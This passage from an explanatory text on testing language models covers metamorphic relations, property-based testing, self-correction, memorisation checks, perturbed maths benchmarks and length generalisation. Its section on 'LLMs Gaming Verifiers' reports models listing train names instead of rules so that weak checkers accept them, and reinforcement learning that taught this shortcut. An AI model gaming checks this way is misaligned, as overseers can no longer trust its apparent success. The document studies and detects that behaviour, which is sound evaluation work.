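A tester can also check a *property*, a statement that must hold for all inputs if the procedure is right. For example, the tester can ask a model for 3,405,321,647 + 2,362,148,355 and then for the same sum with the numbers swapped. If the totals differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the right total. A property that links the answers to two or more related inputs is called a *metamorphic relation*. Tsong Yueh Chen and others proposed testing with such relations in 1998. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic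 Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models.

### Generating inputs and shrinking failures

QuickCheck is a tool that automates this kind of testing for programs written in the language Haskell. The programmer first writes each property as a short piece of code. For a function that reverses a list, Claessen and Hughes give three:

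- Reversing a list with one item leaves it unchanged.
- Reversing two lists joined together gives the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first.
- Reversing a list twice restores it.

A *generator* then produces random inputs that start small and gradually get larger. QuickCheck evaluates the property on 100 of them by default and reports any input that violates it. In an example from Claessen and Hughes, the programmer misstates the second law by leaving the two parts in their original order. The first test finds a counterexample, the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining and then reversing them gives 1, −2, 2, but under the mistaken law the result would be 2, 1, −2.

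Random counterexamples can be too large to understand, so Andy Gill, an early user, extended the tool to look for a smaller input that still violates the property. This step is now called *shrinking*. The programmer supplies a function that lists simpler versions of any input. The tool tries these, moves to one that still fails, and repeats until no simpler version fails.

A shrunk counterexample is small but not necessarily the smallest possible. Pike (2014), in *SmartCheck*, notes that proving that no smaller input fails would take exhaustive testing or a mathematical proof. In Pike's example, an input is five lists of 16-bit integers. Totals that go out of range wrap around, so −20,000 + −20,000 gives 25,536. The property is that if each list sums to less than 256, the total is less than 1,280. Two numbers are enough to violate it, but the average counterexample had 83 numbers before shrinking.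 A carefully written shrinking function reduced the average to 10, and Pike's own tool reduced it to 6.

Shrinking can also produce inputs that the generator would never have made. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, avoids this by simplifying the random choices that produced a failing input, rather than the input itself, and then generating a new input from the simpler choices (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*).

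The generator also determines how much evidence a passed test provides. Claessen and Hughes tested the property that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded any that were out of order, which removed most of the longer ones. All 100 tests passed, but only 19 involved a list with more than one item. In another case study, more than 95 per cent of the tests that met a property's condition were trivial. The program passed every test, which the paper describes as "a false sense of security". Directly generating suitable inputs lowered the trivial share to between 20 and 25 per cent.

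A violation can also mean that the property is wrong. In that second case study, QuickCheck found no errors in the program but found some in the properties that Claessen and Hughes had written for it. Even a familiar law may hold for only some inputs. For example, computer addition is associative for whole numbers but not for decimals stored as floating-point numbers, because their sums are rounded.

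### Laws that a wrong procedure obeys

Suppose f(a, b) is a model's answer to a + b, and a tester checks three laws of addition: f(a, b) = f(b, a), f(f(a, b), c) = f(a, f(b, c)) and f(a, 0) = a. A model that adds each column but drops the carries satisfies all three, because the order and grouping of the digits in a column don't affect the result, and adding 0 changes nothing. This model gets nearly every random ten-digit sum wrong, but no number of tests of these laws would reveal the error.

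A fourth law is that adding b + 1 to a should give one more than adding b, so f(a, b + 1) = f(a, b) + 1. The tester does the "+ 1" on the right by counting. Carry-free addition fails this law at a = 5 and b = 4, where f(5, 5) = 0 but f(5, 4) + 1 = 10.

| Property | School algorithm | Carry-free | Short-carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(a, b) = f(b, a) | holds | holds | holds |
| f(a, 0) = a | holds | holds | holds |
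| f(f(a, b), c) = f(a, f(b, c)) | holds | holds | fails at 9,999, 1 and 9,990 |
| f(a, b + 1) = f(a, b) + 1 | holds | fails at 5 and 4 | fails at 9,999 and 0 |

The counting law and f(a, 0) = a together determine addition completely, by induction on b. When b = 0, the answer is a, which is right. If f(a, b) = a + b for some b, the counting law gives f(a, b + 1) = a + b + 1, so the answer is also right for b + 1. The answer is therefore right for every b.

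A set of properties is *complete* if the right function is the only one that satisfies all of them. If other functions satisfy them too, the properties are only *necessary*. Violating one proves that the model is wrong, but a model that satisfies them all could still be wrong. The first two laws for reversing a list are complete, because they let us split any list into single items and work out its reverse. The third law alone is only necessary, because a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies it.

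Adding one law can make a necessary set complete. For example, the laws f(a, 0) = a and f(f(a, b), c) = f(a, f(b, c)) become complete if we add f(a, 1) = a + 1, because the counting law then follows. A complete set determines every answer, so it amounts to a definition of the function, and nobody has such a definition for a good summary.

### Complete properties can still make weak tests

If a complete set of properties holds on every input, the model is right. But a tester checks only some inputs, and a wrong model may violate the properties on very few inputs. Carry-free addition fails about 18 per cent of random checks of the counting law, so 15 checks have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. The short-carry model fails only about once in 5,300 checks. When it loses a carry in f(a, b), it usually loses the same carry in f(a, b + 1), so both answers are wrong by the same amount and the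 law still holds. The tester would need roughly 16,000 random checks to find this fault with 95 per cent probability, compared with about 950 sums if the right answers are known.

A function can be wrong on half its domain and still almost never violate the counting law. Suppose a model adds numbers of up to ten digits correctly when b is below 5 billion, but returns a total that is 1 too high otherwise. It violates the law only at b = 4,999,999,999, one value of b in ten billion, so a million random checks would almost certainly all pass. The law f(a, b) = f(b, a) is much too weak to determine addition, but this model violates it on half of all random pairs, whenever exactly one of the numbers is 5 billion or more. A tester should therefore use several properties, including ones that are redundant in theory.

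### The linearity test

For some properties, a function that passes most random checks is provably close to one that satisfies the property everywhere. The best-known case is the linearity test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1993. It applies to functions that take a string of n bits and return one bit. We add two strings bit by bit, ignoring carries, so 101 + 110 = 011.

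A function f is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The linear functions are the *parities*, each of which returns 1 if an odd number of positions in a fixed set contain a 1. To test f, we draw two strings x and y uniformly at random and check whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). If f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction e of inputs, each check fails with probability at least e.

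The proof gives each linear function L a score equal to the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with L minus the fraction on which it disagrees. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of these scores add up to 1, and that a random check passes with probability ½ + ½ × (the sum of the scores' cubes). Since each cube is a score times its square, the sum of the cubes can't exceed the largest score. If f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction e of inputs, the largest score is at most 1 − 2e, so the check passes with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − 2e) = 1 − e.

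The function that returns the majority of three bits agrees with "return the first bit" on six of the eight inputs, and no parity agrees on more, so e = 1/4. Its scores are ½ for each of the three single bits, −½ for the parity of all three, and 0 for every other parity. The cubes of these scores add up to 1/4, so a random check passes with probability 5/8 and fails with probability 3/8, which is more than the guaranteed minimum of 1/4.

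If about 3/e checks all pass, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that f differs from some linear function on less than a fraction e of inputs, by the same calculation as for the rule of three. For e = 1 per cent, that takes 299 checks, or 897 questions to the model. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the strings, and the tester doesn't need to know any of the right answers.

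The linearity test doesn't identify which linear function f is close to. A model that always returns 0 passes every check, because "always 0" is the parity of no positions. But any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the right function is known to be some parity, and f is within 1 per cent of a wrong one, then five fresh inputs with known answers will show the error more than 96 per cent of the time. Without the linearity test, ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent would take 299 known answers. The test reduces the number needed this much because the right function is assumed to be a parity.

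### Correcting answers with other answers

If f is close to a linear function L, a procedure called a *self-corrector* can compute L(x) even for an x on which f is wrong. We draw a random string y, run the model on x + y and y, and add the two outputs. If both are right, their sum is L(x + y) + L(y) = L(x). Both x + y and y are uniformly random strings, so if f is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, the sum is wrong with probability at most 2e. We can reduce this error by repeating the procedure with new random values of y and taking the majority result. With e = 5 per cent, the majority of five tries is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

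The same idea works for ordinary addition. The short-carry model gets 3,405,321,647 + 2,362,148,355 wrong. We can add 2,718,281,828 to the first number and 3,141,592,653 to the second, then ask the model for the new sum, 6,123,603,475 + 5,503,741,008. Neither this sum nor 2,718,281,828 + 3,141,592,653 has a long carry, so the model gets both right, with totals of 11,627,344,483 and 5,859,874,481. Subtracting the second total from the first gives 5,767,470,002, the correct answer to the original sum.

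Self-correction is pointless for addition, because anyone who can do these extra additions and subtractions exactly could have added the original numbers. It is more useful when the correction is easier than the task. For example, for random r and s, a × b is the sum of four products: (a − r)(b − s), (a − r)s, r(b − s) and rs. So a tester who can only add and subtract can correct a model's multiplication. Claessen and Hughes cite this line of work and note that it applies only in particular domains.

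### Evaluating a model that may have seen the answers

Self-correction also helps when the model may have been trained on the test items. Talwar considers an evaluator whose labelled items (inputs with their right answers) may all have been in the training data. The evaluator can also draw fresh inputs without known answers and ask the model about them. The evaluator knows that the right function belongs to some class, such as the parities of 100 bits, but not which member of the class it is.

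A model can be right on every labelled item and pass the linearity test, which checks that it is close to some parity, without having learned the correct parity. Talwar gives the example of a model that has memorised 4,000 labelled items and follows the wrong parity on all other inputs. It passes the linearity test because a random string of 100 bits is almost never one of the 4,000, but it is wrong on half of all inputs.

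Talwar solves this by comparing the labels with self-corrected answers instead of the model's direct ones. For each labelled item x, the evaluator draws a random y and adds the model's answers for x + y and y. Both strings are almost certainly not among the memorised items, so the result comes from the parity the model follows elsewhere. The self-corrected answers will match only about 2,000 of the 4,000 labels. The evaluator then measures how often the model's direct answers differ from the self-corrected ones on fresh inputs. Adding this rate to the self-corrected answers' error rate on the labelled items gives an estimated upper limit on the model's overall error rate.

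This comparison is valid even if the model was trained on the labelled items, because the self-corrected answers always follow a single parity. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities of 100 bits. By a standard bound, about 3,650 random labelled items are enough to estimate the accuracy of all of them at once to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate therefore holds for whichever parity the model learned from the items.

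With fresh labelled items, the evaluator would need only about 100 for the same precision. Talwar's method therefore makes old labels usable but needs more of them. Talwar also proves that the number of labels needed can't be much smaller than the number needed to identify the right function within its class, which is about 100 for parities of 100 bits. With fewer, several parities fit all the labels, and a model may have learned any of them. The evaluator can't tell whether the model learned the right one, no matter how many unlabelled questions the model answers.

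Talwar argues that evaluating an existing model can be worthwhile even when the evaluator has enough labelled items to learn the right function and train a new model. Many tasks may share one large model, training can be expensive, and an evaluator may want several measurements of the same model. Learning can also be harder than evaluating. Computer scientists believe that finding the right parity is computationally impractical when a small fraction of the labels are wrong, but Talwar's method still works efficiently.

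The method also works for functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. It needs a self-corrector for a class of functions that contains the right one, and Talwar leaves finding more self-correctors to future work. For language tasks, the closest thing Talwar mentions is shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions.

### Relations between sentences

In language tasks, testers mostly rely on relations that correct answers must satisfy but that fall far short of guaranteeing correctness. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 such relations from earlier papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two things in a text are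 related. Each of the 561,267 tests consisted of an original input and one or more altered versions.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example of testing the rule that extra spaces shouldn't change an answer. A passage said that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked what geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o first answered "unknown", which is right because the passage doesn't say. With extra spaces in the input, it answered "cirque".

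The models violated the relations in 18 per cent of tests on average, ranging from 14 per cent for GPT-4 to 21 per cent for Hermes 2. Violation rates varied far more between relations than between models. Under one relation, if A implies B and B implies C, a model shouldn't judge that A contradicts C, and the models almost never violated this. Under another, if we swap the two things in a one-way relationship, the model should give the opposite relationship, so that "parent of" becomes "child of". The models violated that one 80 per cent of the time. A violation rate therefore means little unless the tester also specifies the relation.

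The original inputs had known answers, so Cho and colleagues could check what the relations missed:

| | Answer to original input right | Answer to original input wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

Only about a quarter of the wrong answers to original inputs came with a violation. The altered input often led to the same mistake, as with the short-carry model and the counting law. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes this as a basic limit on using paraphrases to detect invented facts, since a model may repeat the same false statement however the question is worded. In 11 per cent of tests, the answer to the original input was right but there was still a violation. Testing only the original inputs would have missed any real errors among these.

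Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged that 62 per cent showed a fault in the model and 38 per cent were false alarms. In *LLMORPH*, they report that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. For example, a step meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul".

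Other false alarms came from how the answers were compared. Two free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words, so Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score their similarity from 0 to 1. They counted answers as the same above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. This method often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the passage gave no answer. Some questions also had more than one right answer. For example, a model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I could correctly say "son" one time and "successor" the next.

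### When a relation holds only approximately

A number and its negative always have the same square, so a squaring program that gives different results for them must be wrong. Relations between sentences are rarely so exact. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with the rule that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review shouldn't change its label of positive, neutral or negative. That rule is reasonable for three broad labels but would be wrong for a numerical score, which Cho and colleagues note may legitimately rise even when "great" is changed to "superb".

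A tester can make a relation safer by weakening it, for instance by requiring only that the score doesn't fall, but a weaker relation misses more faults. Zheng and colleagues describe this trade-off as a central tension in testing language models. It also affects relations that language models write, many of which sound plausible but are invalid.

Random errors can also make a model fail these tests even when it follows a correct procedure. If it errs on 1 per cent of inputs, it will violate f(a, b) = f(b, a) about 2 per cent of the time, because an error in either answer is enough. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend running each test several times and comparing the distributions of answers, and they criticise the many studies that rely on only one or a few runs.

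Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 tests that had failed, for ten runs each in total. Only 28 per cent failed every time, and 62 per cent failed at least six times. Repetition helps separate slips from systematic errors, but it doesn't identify false alarms. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21 per cent of the real faults and 23 per cent of the false alarms failed all ten runs. False alarms can recur because, if an alteration has changed the meaning of a question, a good model should give a different answer from the original one in every run.

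With an approximate relation, the tester has to estimate how often a correct model would violate it. People can check a random sample of the violations for each relation, since the false-alarm rates differ so much. The tester can also use the relation only for comparisons. Cho and colleagues suggest running the same tests before and after a developer changes a model and looking for a significant rise in violations. Alterations that distort the question affect both versions, so many of the false alarms should not count towards the difference.

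When the output is a program, outputs can be compared exactly. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that uses several wordings to ask a model for the same program, then runs the resulting programs on random inputs. If two programs return different results, at least one is wrong, provided that the wordings mean the same thing and the request covers those inputs. The alterations still need checking. The survey cites a study of tools that detect faults in code, which found that many published alterations meant to preserve a program's behaviour changed it.

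## What happens when models face altered versions of the same problem?

Mia buys 4 pens at €3 each and pays with a €20 note, so she gets €8 change. A model that answers "8" may have calculated the answer or memorized the problem from its training data. To find out which, a tester can alter the problem, calculate the new answer, and check whether the model's answer matches.

One option is to change the names and numbers. For example, Omar buys 5 notebooks at €2 each and also pays with a €20 note. The method is still to multiply and then subtract from 20. Another option is to add a sentence that makes the old method wrong. For example, Mia still takes 4 pens, but the shop gives her one free for every three she buys.

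| What the model does | Mia's pens | Omar's notebooks | Mia's pens, one free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Recalls the method | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Works out what the text implies | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Changing the numbers exposes a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that has memorised the method, because the method still works. The version with the free pen exposes both, but it wouldn't expose a model that treats every extra detail as important. To detect that, the tester needs to add a detail that should make no difference, such as two of the pens being shorter than the others.

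These tests resemble the metamorphic relations used to check outputs when nobody knows the right answers. Here the tester knows the answers, so they can catch a model that makes the same mistake on both versions.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning. Earlier that year, *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) applied the same idea to MATH, a set of harder competition problems. It called the drop in performance on new versions the "reasoning gap" and promised new versions every quarter.

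Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) criticised the statistics behind GSM-Symbolic. Their paper, *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, uses it as a case study in how researchers can become overconfident without proper statistical tests. A score of 90 per cent on the 100 original questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a small drop could easily be noise.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. Because fifty versions of one problem aren't independent questions, they used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty and estimates whether new versions are harder than the originals. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. For five of those, the change wasn't significant under any of four other prompt formats.

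They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After they accounted for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer statistically significant. A model that fails on larger numbers may be weak at arithmetic rather than at working out what to calculate. To separate the two, a tester should change the names while keeping the numbers about the same size, and test larger numbers separately.

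The reanalysis undermines the claim that language models in general fail this test, but some of the drops may still be real. If no model's performance had really changed, about one in 20 would have looked significant by chance, well below the eight that did. The models all answered the same questions, though, so their results aren't independent evidence. A small real drop may also fail to reach significance.

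### Details that shouldn't matter

In one test, GSM-Symbolic added a sentence with an irrelevant number to each problem. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, dropped from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 LessWrong post, repeated this test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original sentences were never released, so Opus wrote new ones, which gave 945 usable questions. The models' scores fell by almost as much as in the original study, but many of the new sentences weren't clearly irrelevant. In one basketball problem, the added sentence described a review that changed three of a player's baskets from 3-pointers to 2-pointers, which could well affect the player's total.

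GPT-5.5 then checked every sentence and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. For example, a problem about a later month mentioned that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February. On the 117 questions containing these sentences, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The post concludes that the original finding no longer describes the best models. But in its own tests, the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024 also showed no clear drop on the filtered questions, so the difference seems to come from the questions and not from progress in the models. The original may have largely tested how models deal with ambiguity.

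The test could have missed a modest drop, because with 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95 per cent, the margin of error is about four points. The filter is another reason for caution, because it was a language model. If GPT-5.5 misjudges the same sentences as other models, it will have removed some of the fair questions that models get wrong. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36 per cent of the sentences instead of 12, and the two agreed only weakly. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either filter, which is reassuring, but it would be better to have people judge which sentences matter.

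### When the old method stops working

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes two altered versions of each competition problem. A "simple perturbation" leaves the solution method intact. A "hard perturbation" changes few words but makes the original method wrong, so a model that has learned a shortcut solves the original and the simple version but fails on the hard one.

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x² + 6x + 10. The standard method is to halve the 6 and change its sign, which gives x = −3 and a smallest value of 1. If the tester changes the expression to x² + 8x + 20, the same method gives x = −4 and a smallest value of 4. If the tester also requires x to be at least 0, the smallest value becomes 20, at x = 0, but a model that ignores the new condition still answers 4.

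The hard version usually also requires more skill, so a model may score lower on it because the problem is too difficult, rather than because the model was using a memorised method. The wrong answers help to distinguish these explanations. If the old method gives 4, a model that answers 4 has probably used that method, while a model that answers 17 has made some other mistake. Testers can therefore work out the old method's answer in advance and count how often the model gives it.

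In an extreme case, the change leaves the problem with no answer, as when Mia pays for her €12 of pens with a €10 note. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) took the 100 problems used in GSM-Symbolic and altered them in seven ways, to increasing degrees. The stronger models coped with most changes of format and wording. They did far worse on problems they should have declined to answer, and worst on those with an impossible premise.

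A model may detect that a problem is flawed and still answer it, either because it treats the flaw as a typing error or because training has rewarded it for always giving a number. The tester could check by asking separately whether the problem has a solution. If the model answers that it doesn't, the fault lies in how it responds rather than in its ability to detect the flaw.

### Changes of wording and layout in 2026

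The strongest models of 2026 no longer lose accuracy on school mathematics problems when the names, numbers or wording change, or when clearly irrelevant facts are added. Some of them lose only a little on altered versions of much harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. Accuracy dropped on average by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

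Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped by 52 per cent, although the model had handled irrelevant facts in school problems without trouble. Open-weight models also lost much of their accuracy, and some scored zero on certain changes. They performed fairly well when the changes replaced words with synonyms, but badly when the changes scrambled the syntax or encoded the text visually.

The paper concludes that these models' reasoning is too closely fitted to standard text. But a model has to decode a scrambled problem before solving it, and may fail at the decoding. Being unable to read scrambled problems doesn't refute the claim only that a model can solve problems written in ordinary English. Asking the model to restore the original text first would show which step it gets wrong.

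Rewording has also lowered scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports an average drop of 7.0 points across six models, and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. It attributes much of the drop to memorisation, because it estimates that 13.8 per cent of MMLU's questions had leaked into training data. But leaks were more common than average in science and mathematics, at 18.1 per cent, while the largest drops were in law and ethics. A small change of wording in a law or ethics question can change the right answer, so some of the drop may come from the rewriting. Having people answer both versions would help show whether it does.

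Models may also have memorised answers to professional exams, because sample papers are often online. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models 30 sample exams for software testers, with 1,171 questions in all. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the pass mark of 65 per cent on every exam. Ul Haq and Cabot then gave these two models 515 altered questions, in which some words were replaced with synonyms or the answer options were reordered.

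Reordering the options detects a model that has memorised "the answer is c", and substituting synonyms detects one that relies on the exact wording. Neither change would detect a model that can match a term to its textbook definition but can't apply it. This limitation matters for these exams because about two-thirds of the questions test only whether the candidate can recall or understand a concept. A better test of whether the model can apply what it knows would be to change a described project so that a different testing technique becomes the right choice.

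### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these studies compare average scores before and after a change. But a model can keep the same average while getting different versions of a problem wrong, which matters to users who need the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, therefore measures whether a model answers easy questions correctly every time.

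Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One public question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and 432 remain private so that developers can't train on them.

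To choose the seeds, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and put each one four times to each of five models from early 2026. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that, for each seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters answered correctly.

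The scores build on two standard measures:

- *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a prompt is right.
- *pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts are right.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is pᵏ. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, pass@4 is 99.99 per cent and pass^4 is 66 per cent. Testers usually estimate pass^4 from more than four attempts by calculating the share of groups of four that contain no error. Faisal reports six attempts per prompt, which form 15 groups of four. A single wrong attempt appears in ten of them, so it lowers the estimate from 1 to 1/3.

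The family versions apply the same two ideas to all four prompts together. Under *family pass^4*, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. *Family pass@4*, the lenient measure, gives credit if the model solves the family at least once.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts and scored 100 per cent on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8 per cent on family pass^4. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent, and the weakest scored 18.6 per cent.

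A high pass@k is weak evidence of ability, because guessing can also produce one. Someone who tosses a coin to answer a yes-or-no question has a pass@4 of 94 per cent. So the difference between the two family scores, which Kelly and colleagues call the "Family Reliability Gap", may partly reflect lucky guesses by models that can't do the task.

The consistency score is more informative when compared with what random slips would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single attempts. If each answer had an independent 2.2 per cent chance of a slip, the model would get all 16 right about 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). At the opposite extreme, all the errors could come from 12 prompts (2.2 per cent of 544) that it always gets wrong.

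| How the errors of GPT-6.2 Astra might be distributed | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely on every answer | 70% |
| 12 prompts always wrong, each in a different family | 91% |
| 12 prompts always wrong, filling three families | 98% |
| Measured result | 92.4% |

The measured score is far higher than it would be if slips were equally likely everywhere. The same is true of the top five models together, which would score between about 52 and 72 per cent if their slips were independent. These models' errors are therefore concentrated in a few families, and most families have none. For GPT-6.2 Astra, about ten families contain all the errors, with an average of nearly five wrong answers out of 16 in each. If its slips were independent, about 41 families would contain errors, mostly just one each.

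This doesn't prove that the remaining errors are systematic. If one prompt in a family always fails, the family has four wrong answers out of 16. If all four prompts fail a quarter of the time, the family also has four wrong answers on average, and it too would almost never get all 16 right. The first pattern would suggest a fault that one variation triggers, and the second a skill that the model has only partly learned. Distinguishing them requires the results for individual prompts, not just the family score.

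The concentration of errors also matters for predictions about longer tasks. A model may do well on a long task that avoids the kinds of step it often gets wrong, but fail nearly every time on one that includes such a step. Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks as the errors accumulate, which would follow if errors were equally likely at every step.

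The scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose seeds that at least one model had answered wrongly. The choice of models for this filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so the seeds may include fewer questions that are hard for OpenAI's models. Not every seed reveals a systematic weakness, because a question that each model gets wrong at random 2 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance of producing at least one error in 20 answers.

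People aren't perfectly consistent on such questions either. The human raters were right on 90.8 per cent of single attempts, a lower rate than the top five models achieved. To test whether people are more consistent than models, each rater would have to answer every prompt in a family several times.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were about position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and the number of objects (23 per cent). Images appear in 58 per cent of the prompts, so the error rate on those prompts was at least about twice the rate on text prompts. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text, possibly because the mistake occurs when the model reads the picture, before it starts reasoning.

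### A list in place of a rule

When a model's answer is a rule, a tester can alter the problem after the model has answered. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call this *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*. In their puzzles, some trains go east and others west, and the model has to find a rule that explains why. For example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car", but a model could instead write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west".

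An ordinary checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the correct directions. A rule about red cars and a list of train names both pass. Helff and colleagues then rename the trains and cars, leave the colours and other attributes unchanged, and check the same answer again. The rule about red cars still passes, but the list fails because no train is called train0 any more. The model answers only once, so a random slip can't explain why its answer passes one check and fails the other.

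They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. These are the results for some of the models on the 250 hardest:

| Model | Passes after renaming | Passes only before renaming | Ordinary checker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
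| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano would have ranked first under the ordinary checker, although it solved only 3 per cent of the puzzles with a rule that still worked after renaming. Some failed answers were harder to spot than a plain list. One from GPT-5 looked like a general rule, but its conditions named particular cars one after another.

Helff and colleagues trace the problem to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards the ones that pass. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on the puzzles, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming check. After about 250 of 500 training steps, the first copy began to earn rewards for answers that failed after renaming. By the end, its average reward, out of a maximum of 10, was about 3.5 points higher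 under the ordinary checker than under the renaming check. The second copy showed almost no difference.

That experiment is good evidence that a weak checker can teach a model to list examples, but it doesn't show that this kind of training always does. Of the three OLMo-3 models that Helff and colleagues tested, two had received this training and never used the shortcut. The third, which had trained for longer, used it 13 times in 1,000 puzzles. The researchers could only presume how the GPT models were trained, because OpenAI hasn't published the method.

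Renaming rules out only answers that depend on names. A model could still list the attributes of every eastbound train, such as "a train goes east if it has one short red car and two long blue ones, or three green ones, or...". That list would still fit the puzzle after any renaming, but it could be wrong about the next train. To detect such errors, the tester has to apply the model's rule to trains that were not in the puzzle.

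## How long must test inputs be before agreement on them implies agreement everywhere?

Most of these altered problems are about as long as the originals, so they don't test whether a model's procedure still works on longer ones. The short-carry model, for example, fails only at four or more digits. *Length generalisation* is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in the training data. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers that could add numbers up to 2.5 times as long as those in their training data. Their success depended on how the numbers were written and how the network kept track of positions. It also varied widely between training runs that differed only in the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

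A tester wants to know how long test inputs must get before it is safe to stop. Bernot's regularity hypothesis assumes such a length. Researchers have proved that one exists for some kinds of transformer and have given a formula for it, but they have also proved that no formula is possible for other kinds.

### Length complexity

The central idea comes from Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. Take a class of functions that each answer yes or no to any string of letters, and measure the complexity of each function, for instance by the length of the shortest program for it. For two different functions f and g, let d(f, g) be the length of the shortest string on which their answers differ. The *length complexity* of the class is

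N(c) = the largest d(f, g) among all pairs of different functions with complexity at most c.

Suppose the right function and the model's function both belong to the class and have complexity at most c. If they differ at all, they differ on some string of at most N(c) letters. A model that is right on every string of up to N(c) letters is therefore right on every string. For finite automata with c states, N(c) is at most 2c − 2, which is the earlier m + n − 2 bound with m = n = c.

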